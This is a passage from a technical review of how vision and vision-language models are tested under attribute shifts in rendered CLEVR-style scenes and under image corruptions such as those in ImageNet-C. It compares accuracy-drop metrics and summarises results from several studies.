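With $a = 1$, all values are equally common. The slightly unbalanced version uses $a = 1.3$, which makes the most common of eight colours 6.3 times as frequent as the rarest. The long-tailed version uses $a = 2$, which raises this ratio to $2^7 = 128$, so the most common colour accounts for 50.2% of objects and the rarest for 0.4%.

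"Rare" here refers to a value's share of the vehicles in the training set. The set has 20,000 images with three to ten vehicles each, or roughly 130,000 vehicles, so even the rarest colour would appear on about 500 of them. For an attribute with 21 values, such as vehicle model in Super-CLEVR, the same formula with $a = 2$ would make the most common value more than a million times as frequent as the rarest. The last few values would then probably not occur at all among the 130,000 vehicles, and the rare-value shift would partly become an unseen-value shift.

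To test models trained on the long tail, Li and colleagues made one test set with only the frequent values, one with only the rare values, and one with the frequencies reversed.

### Measuring the loss

Let $a$ now be a model's accuracy without the shift and $b$ its accuracy with it. The absolute drop is $a - b$, in percentage points, and the relative drop is $(a - b)/a$. The two measures can rank models differently, as they did for FiLM and NSVQA, two question-answering models that Li and colleagues trained on the long-tailed version. FiLM is a network that uses the question to adjust how it processes the image. NSVQA lists the objects in the image, then runs a program on the list to find the answer.

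| | FiLM | NSVQA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, same frequencies as in training | 63.0% | 92.5% |
| Accuracy, reversed frequencies | 46.7% | 71.3% |
| Absolute drop | 16.3 points | 21.2 points |
| Relative drop | 25.9% | 22.9% |
| Factor by which errors increased | 1.4 | 3.8 |

FiLM looks more robust by the absolute drop and by the growth in errors, though the latter is mostly because NSVQA made so few errors to begin with. NSVQA looks more robust by the relative drop. The choice between the two models for the reversed frequencies should depend only on $b$, which favours NSVQA. It was wrong on fewer than a third of the questions there, while FiLM was wrong on more than half.

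A relative drop can also understate a failure, because it treats 0% as the bottom of the scale. If a classifier falls from 90% to 50% on a task with two equally common answers, its relative drop is 44%, although it now does no better than guessing. Relative drops from different papers, or even from the same paper, may have different denominators. For shifts in frequency, Li and colleagues averaged two drops and divided the average by the accuracy on the balanced version, so their published figures can't be calculated with $(a-b)/a$ alone.

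Either kind of drop isolates the effect of the shift only if the two test sets would otherwise be equally difficult. Always guessing the most common colour in the long-tailed version would be right for 50.2% of objects in that version, 12.5% when colours are balanced and 0.4% when their frequencies are reversed. Part of any drop between these sets therefore comes from this guess becoming less accurate. Wiles and colleagues avoid this problem by varying the training set and using the same balanced test set throughout. If the test set has to change, a tester can train a second model on the test frequencies and compare the two models on the same images.

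An overall accuracy is an average over groups of images, where a group might be "blue cubes". If $\text{acc}(g)$ is the accuracy on group $g$, then

$$b = \sum_g p_{\text{test}}(g)\,\text{acc}(g)$$

As long as the kinds of images within each group don't change, a tester can use the accuracy for each group to calculate $b$ for any other frequencies without running the model again. The lowest of these accuracies, called worst-group accuracy, is a lower bound on $b$ for any frequencies. Testers can also use it to find failures that don't show up in the average. In the correlated training set above, a classifier that calls every red object a cube and every blue object a sphere is right on 90% of the red and blue objects, but on none of the blue cubes.

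Matched pairs also allow a measure called consistency, the share of pairs in which the model gives the same answer to both images. In the earlier example of 1,000 scenes, each rendered with a red cube and with a blue one, the classifier's accuracy fell by 2 points. It was right on only one version in 40 scenes, so its answers differed in at least those 40. Another classifier with the same accuracy on each colour might be right only on the red version in 110 scenes and only on the blue version in 90. Its accuracy would also fall by 2 points, but the change of colour would affect its answer in at least 200 scenes. Consistency has to be read together with accuracy, because a classifier that gives every image the same answer is perfectly consistent however often it is wrong.

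### Small groups

The standard error of an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ independent images is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, so it grows as testers divide their images into smaller groups. The test sets of Jeon and colleagues range from 80 to 3,125 images. The smallest, which shows clothing, has four attributes with two values each, giving 16 combinations with five images each if they are equally common. For a classifier that is right 80% of the time, the standard error is 4.5 percentage points on all 80 images and 18 points on five. The classifier would get all five right about a third of the time, so a perfect score on one combination would be very weak evidence of higher accuracy there. Jeon and colleagues base their conclusions on averages over many settings, which are much less affected by this noise.

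Worst-group accuracy also tends to be too low, because the lowest of many noisy results is likely to be an unlucky one. Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time on each of CLEVR's 24 pairs of shape and colour, and the test set has 50 images of each pair. The lowest of the 24 results will be about 81% on average, so the classifier will seem to have a weak group when it has none. With 5,000 images of each pair, the lowest result would be about 89%. Rendering that many images is easy, but finding 5,000 photographs of each unusual combination may be impossible.

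A network retrained from a different random start will give somewhat different results, and using more test images does not reduce this variation. When Li and colleagues trained NSVQA three times on their default version, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.40 points. They trained most other combinations of model and dataset only once. The differences between FiLM and NSVQA in the table are several times larger than this standard deviation, but a gap of half a point could easily disappear in a second run.

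### Testing a learning method and testing a frozen model

In CoGenT, researchers train a model on condition A and test it on condition B. They know that the training scenes had no red cubes, so a drop in accuracy on red cubes shows how well this way of training works when they are missing. The experiment evaluates a learning method, meaning an architecture together with a training procedure, and can support conclusions such as "this kind of network needs to see a combination before it can recognise it". Researchers can infer little from it about a model trained on different data, even one with the same architecture.

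Researchers must also choose settings such as the learning rate without looking at the shifted images, or the method will benefit from information about the test distribution. Wiles and colleagues mostly chose these settings using images from the same distribution as the training data. For unseen hospitals and camera locations, they used a separate validation set that was itself shifted, which makes the test easier.

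A tester can instead test a finished model on red and blue cubes without training it further. If its answers change with the colour, the model depends on colour, however it came to do so. But with most large models, outsiders don't know how often red cubes appeared in the training data. Without $p_{\text{train}}$, they can't tell which kind of shift the test involves, if any. High accuracy on red cubes might mean that the model can combine familiar attributes in new ways, or only that it has already seen many red cubes.

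Jeon and colleagues trained networks under many different shifts and tested each on a balanced set. They also ran seven frozen vision-language models from 2021 to 2024, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on the same test sets. Each frozen model's accuracy on a given test set was the same whatever shift the other networks had trained under. Its advantage over a standard network still varied, because the standard network's accuracy changed with the shift. A chart of these advantages can therefore make a frozen model look especially robust to spurious correlations only because the standard network did worse under them.

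The wording of the prompt affects the accuracy of frozen models too. On a version of dSprites in which Jeon and colleagues had coloured the flat white shapes, the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5 scored from 49% to 86% across three prompts. The same frozen model scored under 5% on a collection of wildlife photographs, but 91% after further training on that collection, so its low score was not evidence that the architecture could not learn the task.

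Both experiments are called "zero-shot", which can make them hard to tell apart. In *Transfer Learning in Visual and Relational Reasoning*, Jayram, Marois and colleagues (2019) use the term for training a question-answering model on condition A and testing it on condition B without further training, which evaluates a learning method. Jeon and colleagues use it for testing frozen models that were not trained on the benchmark. Jayram and colleagues also report results after brief training on 30,000 samples from condition B. Those scores measure how well a model adapts when examples are available, not whether it was robust without them.

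Many experiments use networks pretrained on ImageNet, so a combination that researchers hold out of the benchmark is not necessarily new to the network. In Jeon and colleagues' controlled tests, pretraining raised the average accuracy of one standard network from 62% to 82%. It may have given the network features that work for any colour, or it may have supplied examples of attribute values that the benchmark left out.

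### Shifts that occur together

Outside the laboratory, several shifts can happen at once. For example, a wildlife camera in a new place photographs a location that is absent from the training data, and some of the species it records may have been rare in that data. Jeon and colleagues tested whether results on single shifts predict results on such combinations.

The study used five datasets in which each image has a label and three other known attributes. Three of the datasets are artificial or tightly controlled (dSprites, a set of simple rendered objects called Shapes3D, and a smaller version of the NORB toy photographs), and the other two contain photographs of faces and clothes. For each dataset, the study created a spurious correlation, a rare-value shift or an unseen-value shift in one attribute, then combined two or all three kinds by applying them to different attributes. In one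 combination, training squares are red, ellipses yellow and hearts blue, while one background colour is missing from training. This gave 33 settings per dataset. Three collections of real images with uncontrolled shifts brought the total to 168 pairs of training and test sets. The study compared 26 methods on these pairs and analysed over 100,000 models.

Accuracy tended to fall as the number of shifts grew, but the losses did not simply add up. A spurious correlation alone reduced accuracy more than a rare-value and an unseen-value shift together, and adding either of those to a correlation caused almost no further loss. Accuracy under a strong correlation was therefore a fair guide to accuracy under combinations that included it, whereas results for rare or unseen values alone overestimated accuracy when the two were combined. Methods that helped with one kind of shift also tended to help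 with the others, even when they were designed for only one.

Two features of the design limit how far this ranking generalises. The correlations were nearly perfect, with counterexamples making up only 1% of the training images (about 11 out of 1,091 for dSprites), and a weaker correlation might have reduced accuracy less than an unseen value did. Accuracy may also have been too low already for another shift to reduce it much. A classifier that relies entirely on colour gets a third of the balanced dSprites images right, the same as guessing among three shapes. Jeon and colleagues did control for the amount of training data by basing the comparison mainly on dSprites and the face photographs, where they could keep the training sets about the same size. In Shapes3D, the correlated training set had 65 images and the rare-value set had 624.

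Pretraining clearly improved robustness both in the controlled tests and on the three uncontrolled collections (wildlife photographs, satellite images and tissue slides). Jeon and colleagues conclude that augmentation, which means randomly altering the training images, for example by changing their colours, did too, but the results on the uncontrolled collections only partly support this. For networks trained from scratch, the augmentation methods averaged 69.8% accuracy in the controlled tests, against 62.4% for a plain ResNet18 (a small convolutional network). On the uncontrolled collections they averaged 51.2%, below ResNet18's 53.9%. With pretraining, they averaged 68.3% on the uncontrolled collections, well above ResNet18's 61.6% but hardly better than the 67.8% of the larger ResNet50.

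## What models did when shape, size, material or colour shifted

On CLEVR-style scenes, models have usually lost accuracy when familiar attributes appeared in new combinations. Training on more images of the same kind hasn't prevented this, but training on more varied combinations has helped a good deal. Most of the evidence comes from question-answering models. The main exception is CLEVR-Hans, where one of the clearest failures was that of an ordinary image classifier.

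### Cubes and cylinders swap colours

Johnson and colleagues ran the CoGenT test in 2016 on the question-answering models of the time. Their best model used spatial attention, which gives more weight to the parts of the image that matter for the question. They trained it on condition A and tested it on new scenes from that condition and from condition B, where cubes and cylinders swap colours. It named the colour of these shapes correctly 85% of the time in condition A but only 51% of the time in condition B. Its accuracy in naming their material fell from 90% to 81%.

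Sphere colour was the control in this test, and each model did about equally well on it in both conditions, so the images in condition B were probably not harder in general.

The best model scored 51% in condition B, so it still recognised the colour of many objects whose pairing of colour and shape was new. It would have scored 0% if it had always chosen a colour it had seen on that shape, and 12.5% if it had guessed at random among the eight colours. Johnson and colleagues concluded that the models learn strong biases about colour and cannot overcome them when conditions change, which is a little too strong for this model.

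The parts of the model that combined the convolutional network's output with the question must have learnt the bias that cubes are never red. The convolutional network itself can't have learnt it, because Johnson and colleagues did not adjust it on CLEVR after its ImageNet training. EditCLEVR's frozen networks and trained probes later showed a similar pattern.

The fall on material questions is harder to explain, because both materials occur with every shape and colour in condition A. It may have come from questions that identified the object by its colour, such as "What is the red cube made of?", since a model that had trouble recognising red cubes would sometimes have picked the wrong object. The other models did no worse on material questions, but they were much worse at attribute questions to begin with.

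The training questions may also have affected the result. Berlot-Attwell, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute Diversity Determines the Systematicity Gap in VQA*, point out that CoGenT removes the held-out combinations from the training images but not from the training questions. In condition A, the right answer to "Are there any red cubes?" is always no. A model could learn from this that red cubes don't exist, which is worse than being trained on no questions about them.

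Later models did better on standard CLEVR, but *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of tests for models that handle images and text, reports that many with nearly perfect scores still lost substantial accuracy between CoGenT's conditions A and B. Researchers reduced the loss by supervising the steps behind each answer, by encouraging models to represent attributes separately, and by augmenting the training images, but none of these methods eliminated it.

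### An image classifier that relied on gray

In *Right for the Right Concept*, Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020) used CLEVR's software to make CLEVR-Hans, an image classification task. The class of an image depends on which objects it contains. In two of the three classes, the training images also have a misleading regularity that the test images lack.

| Class | Rule | Training and validation images | Test images |
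|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A large cube and a large cylinder | The large cube is always gray | The large cube has a random colour |
| 2 | A small sphere and a small metal cube | The small sphere is always metal | The small sphere is metal or rubber |
| 3 | A large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere | No extra regularity | No change |

Each class has 3,000 training images, 750 validation images and 750 test images. A standard convolutional classifier scored 99.6% on the validation images, which share the regularities of the training set, and 70.3% on the test images. Stammer and colleagues report that the gray cube caused most of the difficulty, while the metal sphere seemed to cause none.

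The score of 70.3% is close to what complete reliance on gray would produce. If the large cubes in the test images take all eight colours equally often, one in eight is still gray. A classifier that recognises class 1 only by a gray cube, and makes no other mistakes, would have an average accuracy of

$$\frac{12.5\% + 100\% + 100\%}{3} = 70.8\%$$

The network had therefore probably learnt very little about class 1 beyond the cube's colour. In a larger version with seven classes, four of them with misleading regularities, the same kind of network's accuracy fell from 96.1% to 84.5%.

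These results are not enough to conclude that networks exploit colour and ignore material. The gray objects were large and the metal spheres were small, so the colour may have been easier to see. Relying on material would also have lowered accuracy less, because a classifier that required a metal sphere could still get about half of class 2 right. Even so, that would have reduced average accuracy by about 17 points, and the gray cube alone already accounts for nearly all of the observed loss.

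Stammer and colleagues tested whether explaining the network's decisions could expose the shortcut and help to remove it. They first used Grad-CAM, which produces heat maps of the image regions that most influence a network's output, but the maps were too vague to show what the network had learnt. They then retrained the network with a penalty for relying on regions outside the objects named in the class rule. The new maps highlighted these objects much more clearly, but test accuracy rose only from 70.3% to 70.8%. A heat map can't distinguish a cube's colour from its shape, because both occupy the same pixels. In the seven-class version, where some rules also involve the positions of objects, the same penalty raised accuracy more, from 84.5% to 89.3%.

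Stammer and colleagues built a neuro-symbolic model, which first converts the image into a list of objects with their attributes and then classifies the list. They trained the first part on standard CLEVR, where colour and shape are independent, but the second part still learnt the shortcut. The model scored 98.6% on validation images and 81.7% on test images. Its explanations refer to entries in the list, so a reader can see when "gray" was the reason for a decision. When Stammer and colleagues used the true class rules as feedback on these explanations, test accuracy rose to 91.3%, and it was nearly perfect when they also replaced the model's list with the correct one. Someone who already knows the rule can therefore correct the model, but the experiment did not measure how often a person would notice the shortcut by reading the explanations.

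They also tried a simpler correction, which penalised any use of the colour gray. Accuracy on class 1 rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but the average over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%, so accuracy averaged over the other two classes must have fallen from about 96% to about 83%. The uncertainties are large (6.5 points either way on the final average), but the correction probably reduced accuracy on classes where gray had never been a problem.

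### One missing combination

CoGenT withholds eight pairings of shape and colour at once. In CLEVR-HOPE, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues ran 29 separate experiments, each withholding one pair of attribute values from both the images and the questions. For the pair "rubber cylinder", for example, the model trained on up to 560,000 questions, but no image showed a rubber cylinder and no question mentioned one.

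Their main model was LXMERT, a question-answering model that processes words and image regions together. They trained one version from scratch, except for its object detector, and fine-tuned another that had been pretrained on other images and text. On six of the pairs, they also trained Tensor-NMN, which assembles a network from smaller modules for each question.

The models could often handle the missing pair. The simplest test is a yes-or-no question about whether the one object in an image has a given pair of attributes, and always answering "no" would be right 75% of the time. With enough training data, over 93% of the combinations of model and missing pair scored higher than that, and some reached 100%. But in ordinary CLEVR scenes, LXMERT was on average 5 to 6 points less accurate on questions about the missing pair than on those about familiar pairs. This gap levelled off as Berlot-Attwell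 and colleagues increased the training set from 25,000 to 560,000 questions. Overall accuracy kept improving, so the extra data helped with familiar and missing pairs alike.

The average gap conceals large differences between pairs of attributes. For pairs with six possible combinations in CLEVR, such as material and shape, the gap settled at 7 to 14 points. For pairs that include colour, which have 16 or 24 combinations, it was typically close to zero. To test whether this was because colour is easier to learn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues used only colour and shape and allowed 4, 8, 16 or 24 combinations in training. The gap was again larger when there were fewer combinations. A model that sees cylinders in only one or two colours can fit its training data without learning to separate colour from shape, even if it sees many cylinders.

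This may explain why CoGenT produced such a large loss while a single missing pairing of colour and shape produced almost none. A model trained on CLEVR-HOPE without cyan cylinders has still seen cylinders in the other seven colours, whereas a model trained on CoGenT has seen them in only four, and shape is a useful guide to colour in its training data. The experiments also used different models, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from the data.

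Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, found a similar pattern in image classifiers. They trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network, to name two attributes of each image, on datasets such as dSprites, Shapes3D and coloured handwritten digits. In one test each attribute had three values, and during training the network saw each value paired with only two of the other attribute's three values. It was almost perfect on these combinations, but its accuracy at recognising digits fell by about 78% on the remaining ones. A transformer, a newer type of network, did no better than the ResNet in their tests.

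Uselis and colleagues also quadrupled the number of training images and still found losses of 60–80% on unseen combinations. This is weaker evidence about the value of more data than it appears, because each attribute value in that experiment was paired with only one value of the other attribute. If every red object is a cube and every cube is red, a model cannot learn from such images, however many there are, which property is the colour and which is the shape. CLEVR-HOPE is a better test of data quantity because its training sets contain the information needed to separate the attributes.

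Greater variety had a much larger effect. Once the training set included more than three-quarters of the possible combinations, accuracy on the rest exceeded 90% on most of the collections. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Uselis and colleagues chose the best version of each network by its score on the test images. They did this to give the networks favourable conditions, so the failures at low variety are more convincing.

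They also have an account of why variety helps. A network represents each image as a vector, and in the networks that generalised well this vector was close to the sum of one vector for each attribute. In that case a network can work out how to represent a red cube without having seen one:

$$v(\text{red, cube}) = v(\text{red, sphere}) + v(\text{blue, cube}) - v(\text{blue, sphere})$$

Uselis and colleagues proved that if a network represents each image as an exact sum of attribute vectors, and those vectors are sufficiently independent, a classifier needs training on only two combinations per attribute value to classify all the others correctly. In their experiments, this additive structure became strong only when the network trained on most of the combinations. When it trained on a moderate variety, colour and shape could each be read from the network's representations but did not yet combine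 by addition.

Changing the network can also help. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero and Barbiero (2025) trained more than 5,000 vision models and tested them on new combinations of known attributes. They report that a design that keeps attributes separate improved accuracy by 23.43% over the baselines and needed 16% more parameters, compared with 600% more for a fully separated design.

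### Rare values and unfamiliar surfaces

In 2022, Li and colleagues used Super-CLEVR, which contains 21 models of cars, motorbikes, aeroplanes, buses and bicycles, to test what happens when attribute values are rare but not absent. They trained FiLM, NSVQA and three other question-answering models, including mDETR and NSCL. mDETR had already learnt from 1.3 million image-text pairs to find the objects that a text mentions. NSCL follows the steps of a question one at a time and uses the answers to learn what words such as "red" refer to in an image.

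They also modified NSVQA to make P-NSVQA. Suppose NSVQA assigns a 55% probability to a car being cyan and 45% to it being blue. It lists the car as cyan and will fail to find it if the question is about the blue car. P-NSVQA keeps both probabilities and uses them in each step of the reasoning, so it can still find the car.

The table's first three columns give each model's accuracy after training on the long-tailed version. The last column gives its accuracy on the rare-value test after training with balanced frequencies.

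| Model | Same frequencies as in training | Rare values only | Frequencies reversed | Rare values only, after balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiLM | 63.0% | 50.1% | 46.7% | 51.8% |
| mDETR | 90.7% | 60.9% | 57.0% | 81.5% |
| NSCL | 91.1% | 60.6% | 55.1% | 86.1% |
| NSVQA | 92.5% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 90.3% |
| P-NSVQA | 95.3% | 82.7% | 79.7% | 94.1% |

NSCL scored 91.1% on the first test but only 60.6% on rare values. After balanced training it scored 86.1% on the same rare-value images, so the scarcity of those values in training lowered its accuracy by about 25 points. The same comparison gives a loss of 21 points for mDETR, 15 for NSVQA, 11 for P-NSVQA and less than 2 for FiLM. FiLM's accuracy fell by 13 points from the first test to the rare-value test, but most of that fall was probably because common answers are easier to guess. The experiment can't show which attribute caused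 the losses, because Li and colleagues made some shapes, colours and materials rare at the same time.

Li and colleagues also changed the vehicles' appearance while keeping the layouts and questions the same. In the plain version, each vehicle has a single colour and material. The middle version changes the colour or material of three visible parts, so a blue car may have a red door. The right answer for the car as a whole is still "blue". The hardest version adds textures such as stripes and dots.

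When Li and colleagues trained NSVQA on plain vehicles, it scored 95.2% on plain vehicles, 82.0% on those with altered parts and 73.1% on those with textures. Training on altered parts raised its score on altered parts to 92.8%, but only to 79.7% on textured vehicles, so training on one change of appearance helped little with the other. After training on textured vehicles, it scored above 92% on all three versions. mDETR benefited much less. Compared with training on plain vehicles, training on textured ones lowered its score on plain vehicles by 10 points, to 83.0%, and raised its score on textured vehicles by only one point.

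Li and colleagues summarised their results as relative drops. The table below also includes a test in which they varied the amount of unnecessary detail in the questions rather than the objects' attributes.

| Model | Appearance | Detail in questions | Frequency of values | Pairing of colour and vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiLM | 4.0% | 21.3% | 28.5% | 9.0% |
| mDETR | 9.8% | 19.1% | 36.3% | 9.5% |
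| NSCL | 15.6% | 0.9% | 37.4% | 15.4% |
| NSVQA | 17.5% | 1.7% | 20.9% | 11.4% |
| P-NSVQA | 12.9% | 0.8% | 13.7% | 7.0% |

No type of model was the most robust to every change. P-NSVQA had the smallest drops for three of the changes, but FiLM and mDETR lost less when the appearance of the vehicles changed. Li and colleagues suggest that the simple modules in the step-by-step models process images less well. Despite its small drop, FiLM was much less accurate than P-NSVQA. It scored only 50–60% in all the appearance tests, while P-NSVQA never scored below 79%.

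Much of the published drop for pairing may come from textures, so those figures need some caution. Li and colleagues compared vehicles with random colours to two sets in which colour depended on the type of vehicle. If the models had relied on links between colour and vehicle, their accuracy should have fallen most after training on the linked sets. Instead, NSVQA fell from 92.8% to about 78% on the linked sets after training on random colours, while after training on either linked set it did about as well on random colours as on the set it had trained on. That 78% is close to its accuracy when trained on untextured vehicles and tested on textured ones, and the other four models show the same match, to within about two points. The linked sets may therefore have had textures that the random set lacked.

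Comparing the two linked sets with each other avoids this problem. When Li and colleagues trained each model on one set and tested it on the other, NSVQA and P-NSVQA lost between 0.7 and 1.6 points, while FiLM, mDETR and NSCL lost between 3 and 6. By this measure, NSVQA is among the most robust of the five to new pairings, although the published table ranks it fourth. Its robustness may come from identifying each object's attributes before processing the question, which gives it fewer opportunities to confuse one attribute with another.

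### Pretrained models in 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments often start with models already trained on large image collections. Pearson, Wray and colleagues (2025) tested three such models in *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models*, using CLEVR's software with cones added as a fourth shape. CLIP matches images to captions. ViLT processes an image and a caption together in one network. The Diffusion Classifier uses an image generator, Stable Diffusion, to judge which caption best fits an image. The underlying models date from 2021 and 2022.

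In the simplest test, each image showed one object, and the model had to choose among all 32 pairs of colour and shape. Pearson and colleagues tested the models as they were, then fine-tuned them on some of the pairs.

| Model | Familiar pairs, after fine-tuning | Held-out pairs, after fine-tuning | Held-out pairs, before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 95.6% | 91.2% | 87.4% |
| ViLT | 94.7% | 77.2% | 44.9% |
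| Diffusion Classifier | 97.2% | 99.5% | 60.0% |

The Diffusion Classifier recognised the held-out pairs at least as well as the familiar ones, while CLIP did slightly worse on the held-out pairs. ViLT labelled cyan cones as blue and gray cylinders as gray cubes. All three models are pretrained, so the held-out pairs may not have been new to any of them.

With two objects in the image, the models ranked in a different order. Each model now had to choose which of three descriptions matched one of the objects. For held-out pairs, ViLT was right 99.3% of the time, CLIP 80.2% and the Diffusion Classifier 72.8%. CLIP scored 90.4% on familiar pairs, but the held-out images were probably harder for it regardless of which combinations were missing from fine-tuning, because it had already scored 16 points lower on them before any fine-tuning. Pearson and colleagues suggest that ViLT may have improved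 because it had fewer options to choose from. All three models struggled to tell whether one object was to the left or right of another when the options included the same two objects in the wrong arrangement.

Uselis and colleagues tested frozen pretrained networks by training small classifiers on their output. All of the networks did better on unseen combinations than the ResNet-50 trained from scratch, but none was perfect, and all improved when the small classifier trained on more varied combinations. Which attributes a network handled well depended on how it had learnt. CLIP was best at colour, while DINOv2, which learns from images without captions, was best at shape, size and orientation.

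Some of the evidence on current vision-language models concerns what they represent rather than how they perform under a shift. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, showed CLEVR scenes to Qwen3-VL-8B, Llama-3.2-11B and LLaVA-7B and asked whether a certain object was present. Simple probes could read the object's colour, size, material and shape from the models' internal states almost perfectly, even when the question did not mention those attributes. If a model fails on such scenes, it is therefore probably not because it lacks information about the attribute. But the probes were trained and tested on the same mixture of attributes, and EditCLEVR showed that a probe can do well under those conditions and still fail when the colours swap. Fedzechkina and colleagues also note that a probe can find information that the model doesn't use.

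There is some evidence that pretrained representations also help in tasks other than recognition. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) tested systems that planned how to push an object to a target position. Two systems that used frozen DINO features coped fairly well when the objects' appearance changed, whereas the performance of one trained only on the task collapsed. All three failed when an object's shape changed, because shape also affects how the object moves when pushed.

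### Colour compared with other attributes

These experiments are good evidence that networks use colour in place of shape when the training images allow it. The classifier in CLEVR-Hans did this with gray cubes. With coloured digits, the networks of Uselis and colleagues lost far more accuracy on the digit than on its colour. At least one attribute in each of their datasets lost no more than 17%, and for the digits that attribute must be colour. Stammer and colleagues describe a network that reached 100% accuracy on coloured digits in training, but only 23% once the colours no longer matched the digits.

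CoGenT shows that shape can also interfere with colour. The best model's accuracy on questions asking for an object's colour fell by 34 points in condition B, which would not have happened if the model had used only the object's colour to answer. Johnson and colleagues reported results for questions about colour and material but not shape, so their experiment can't show whether colour interfered with shape as strongly.

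Much less is known about size and material. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues found the largest gaps for pairs that did not involve colour, but these pairs also have the fewest possible combinations. Li and colleagues kept the frequencies of sizes fixed. Colour may also seem more important than it is because researchers have chosen it most often. They may have done so because CLEVR has eight colours to divide between shapes but only two sizes and two materials. For a fairer comparison, a tester could use CLEVR's generator to make scenes with only two colours. Separate training sets would each link one attribute (colour, size or material) to shape, all with the same strength, and the tester would then compare the resulting classifiers on one balanced set.

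## How corruption benchmarks differ from attribute-shift benchmarks

Many robustness tests for image classifiers degrade the whole image with noise, blur or fog without changing the scene it shows. Researchers call this kind of degradation a corruption and its strength the severity. A classifier can handle corruptions well and attribute shifts badly, or the reverse, so a good score on one kind of test is only weak evidence that the classifier will do well on the other.

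### ImageNet-C

The standard corruption benchmark comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They took the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet and wrote programs that degrade each one in 15 ways:

- Noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise and impulse noise, which resemble the grain of a picture taken in poor light or the stray pixels left by transmission errors.
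- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- Digital: contrast, elastic stretching of small regions, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each of the 15 corruptions has five severities, so every photograph has 75 degraded versions. None of the resulting 3.75 million test images needed a new label. The programs vary the corruption where possible, for example by generating a different fog pattern for every photograph. Researchers may train on any other images, but Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions because they want to know how well a classifier performs on degradations that are new to it.

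To summarise the results, let $E_{s,c}^f$ be the share of images that classifier $f$ gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Some corruptions are much harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by the errors of AlexNet, an early convolutional network:

$$\text{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of this ratio over the 15 corruptions. A lower mCE is better, and AlexNet scores 100% by definition.

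Averaged over the five severities, ResNet-50 got about 54% of the foggy images wrong and AlexNet got 81.9% wrong, so ResNet-50's corruption error for fog is 66%, the ratio of the two. With JPEG compression, ResNet-50's average error was about 47% and AlexNet's was 60.7%, giving a corruption error of 77%. ResNet-50 therefore scores worse on JPEG compression than on fog, even though it made fewer mistakes there, because the drop in AlexNet's error rate from fog to JPEG was larger. Over all 15 corruptions, ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) was 76.7%.

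Much of that improvement on AlexNet has nothing to do with corruption. ResNet-50 was already wrong less often on clean photographs (23.9% against 43.5%). Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also report a relative version that subtracts the clean error from both sides:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^f - E_{\text{clean}}^f\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}$$

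Fog lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 30 points and AlexNet's by 38, a relative corruption error of 79% for ResNet-50. JPEG compression lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 23 points and AlexNet's by 17, a relative error of 132%. ResNet-50's relative error averaged 105% over all corruptions, and Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed between the two networks.

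That conclusion depends on the measure. Their figures imply that AlexNet's accuracy fell from 56.5% to about 21%, and ResNet-50's from 76% to about 39%. The absolute drops are 35 and 37 points, but the relative drops are 63% and 49%, and by the relative measure ResNet-50 would clearly be more robust.

The best network in the 2019 paper had an mCE of 62.2%, and researchers soon improved on that with larger training sets and new ways of altering the training images. *DINOv3* (2025) presents a large network trained without human labels and reports that this network was the most robust on ImageNet-C of the pretrained networks compared.

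*VLM-RobustBench* (2026) applies the same calculation to vision-language models, but its reference is the model with the lowest clean accuracy instead of AlexNet, so its percentages can't be compared with those above. On a fairly easy set of questions, where the reference model was right 85.3% of the time, the best model made 56–71% as many errors as the reference, depending on the category of corruption. On a harder set, where the reference was right 31.2% of the time, every model scored between 85% and 102%. *VLM-RobustBench* interprets this as evidence that differences in robustness shrink on hard tasks. But a model that gets most questions wrong on clean images can lose few correct answers to corruption, so ratios near 100% would be likely even if some models were much more robust than others.

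### Corruptions that follow the geometry of the scene

ImageNet-C's programs know nothing about distance. They blur a nearby cup as much as the wall behind it, which a moving camera would not do. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, made 20 corruptions, most of which use the depth of each point in the picture. For fog, let $R(x)$ be the clean image at pixel $x$, $d(x)$ the distance to the object there, $A$ the colour of the haze and $\beta$ its thickness. The foggy image is

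$$I(x) = R(x)\,e^{-\beta d(x)} + A\left(1 - e^{-\beta d(x)}\right)$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ per metre, an object 5 metres away keeps 61% of its own light and one 20 metres away keeps only 14%. ImageNet's photographs have no depth record, so Kar and colleagues estimated depth with a separate network. Where a corruption had a counterpart in ImageNet-C, they set its strength so that both altered the images by the same amount on average, according to a standard measure of image similarity. Even classifiers trained for robustness did much worse on the corrupted photographs than on clean ones. The classifiers ranked in broadly the same order on both benchmarks, with some exceptions. For example, the training method ANT beat AugMix on ImageNet-C but only matched it on the new corruptions. Most of the paper's other experiments concern models that estimate depth or surface orientation.

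### Comparing the two kinds of test

| | Corruptions of photographs | Attribute shifts in rendered scenes |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester changes | The pixels of a finished image | The scene description, before the image exists |
| What stays natural | The objects, their settings and how often they go together | Shadows, reflections and overlaps, which fit the edited scene |
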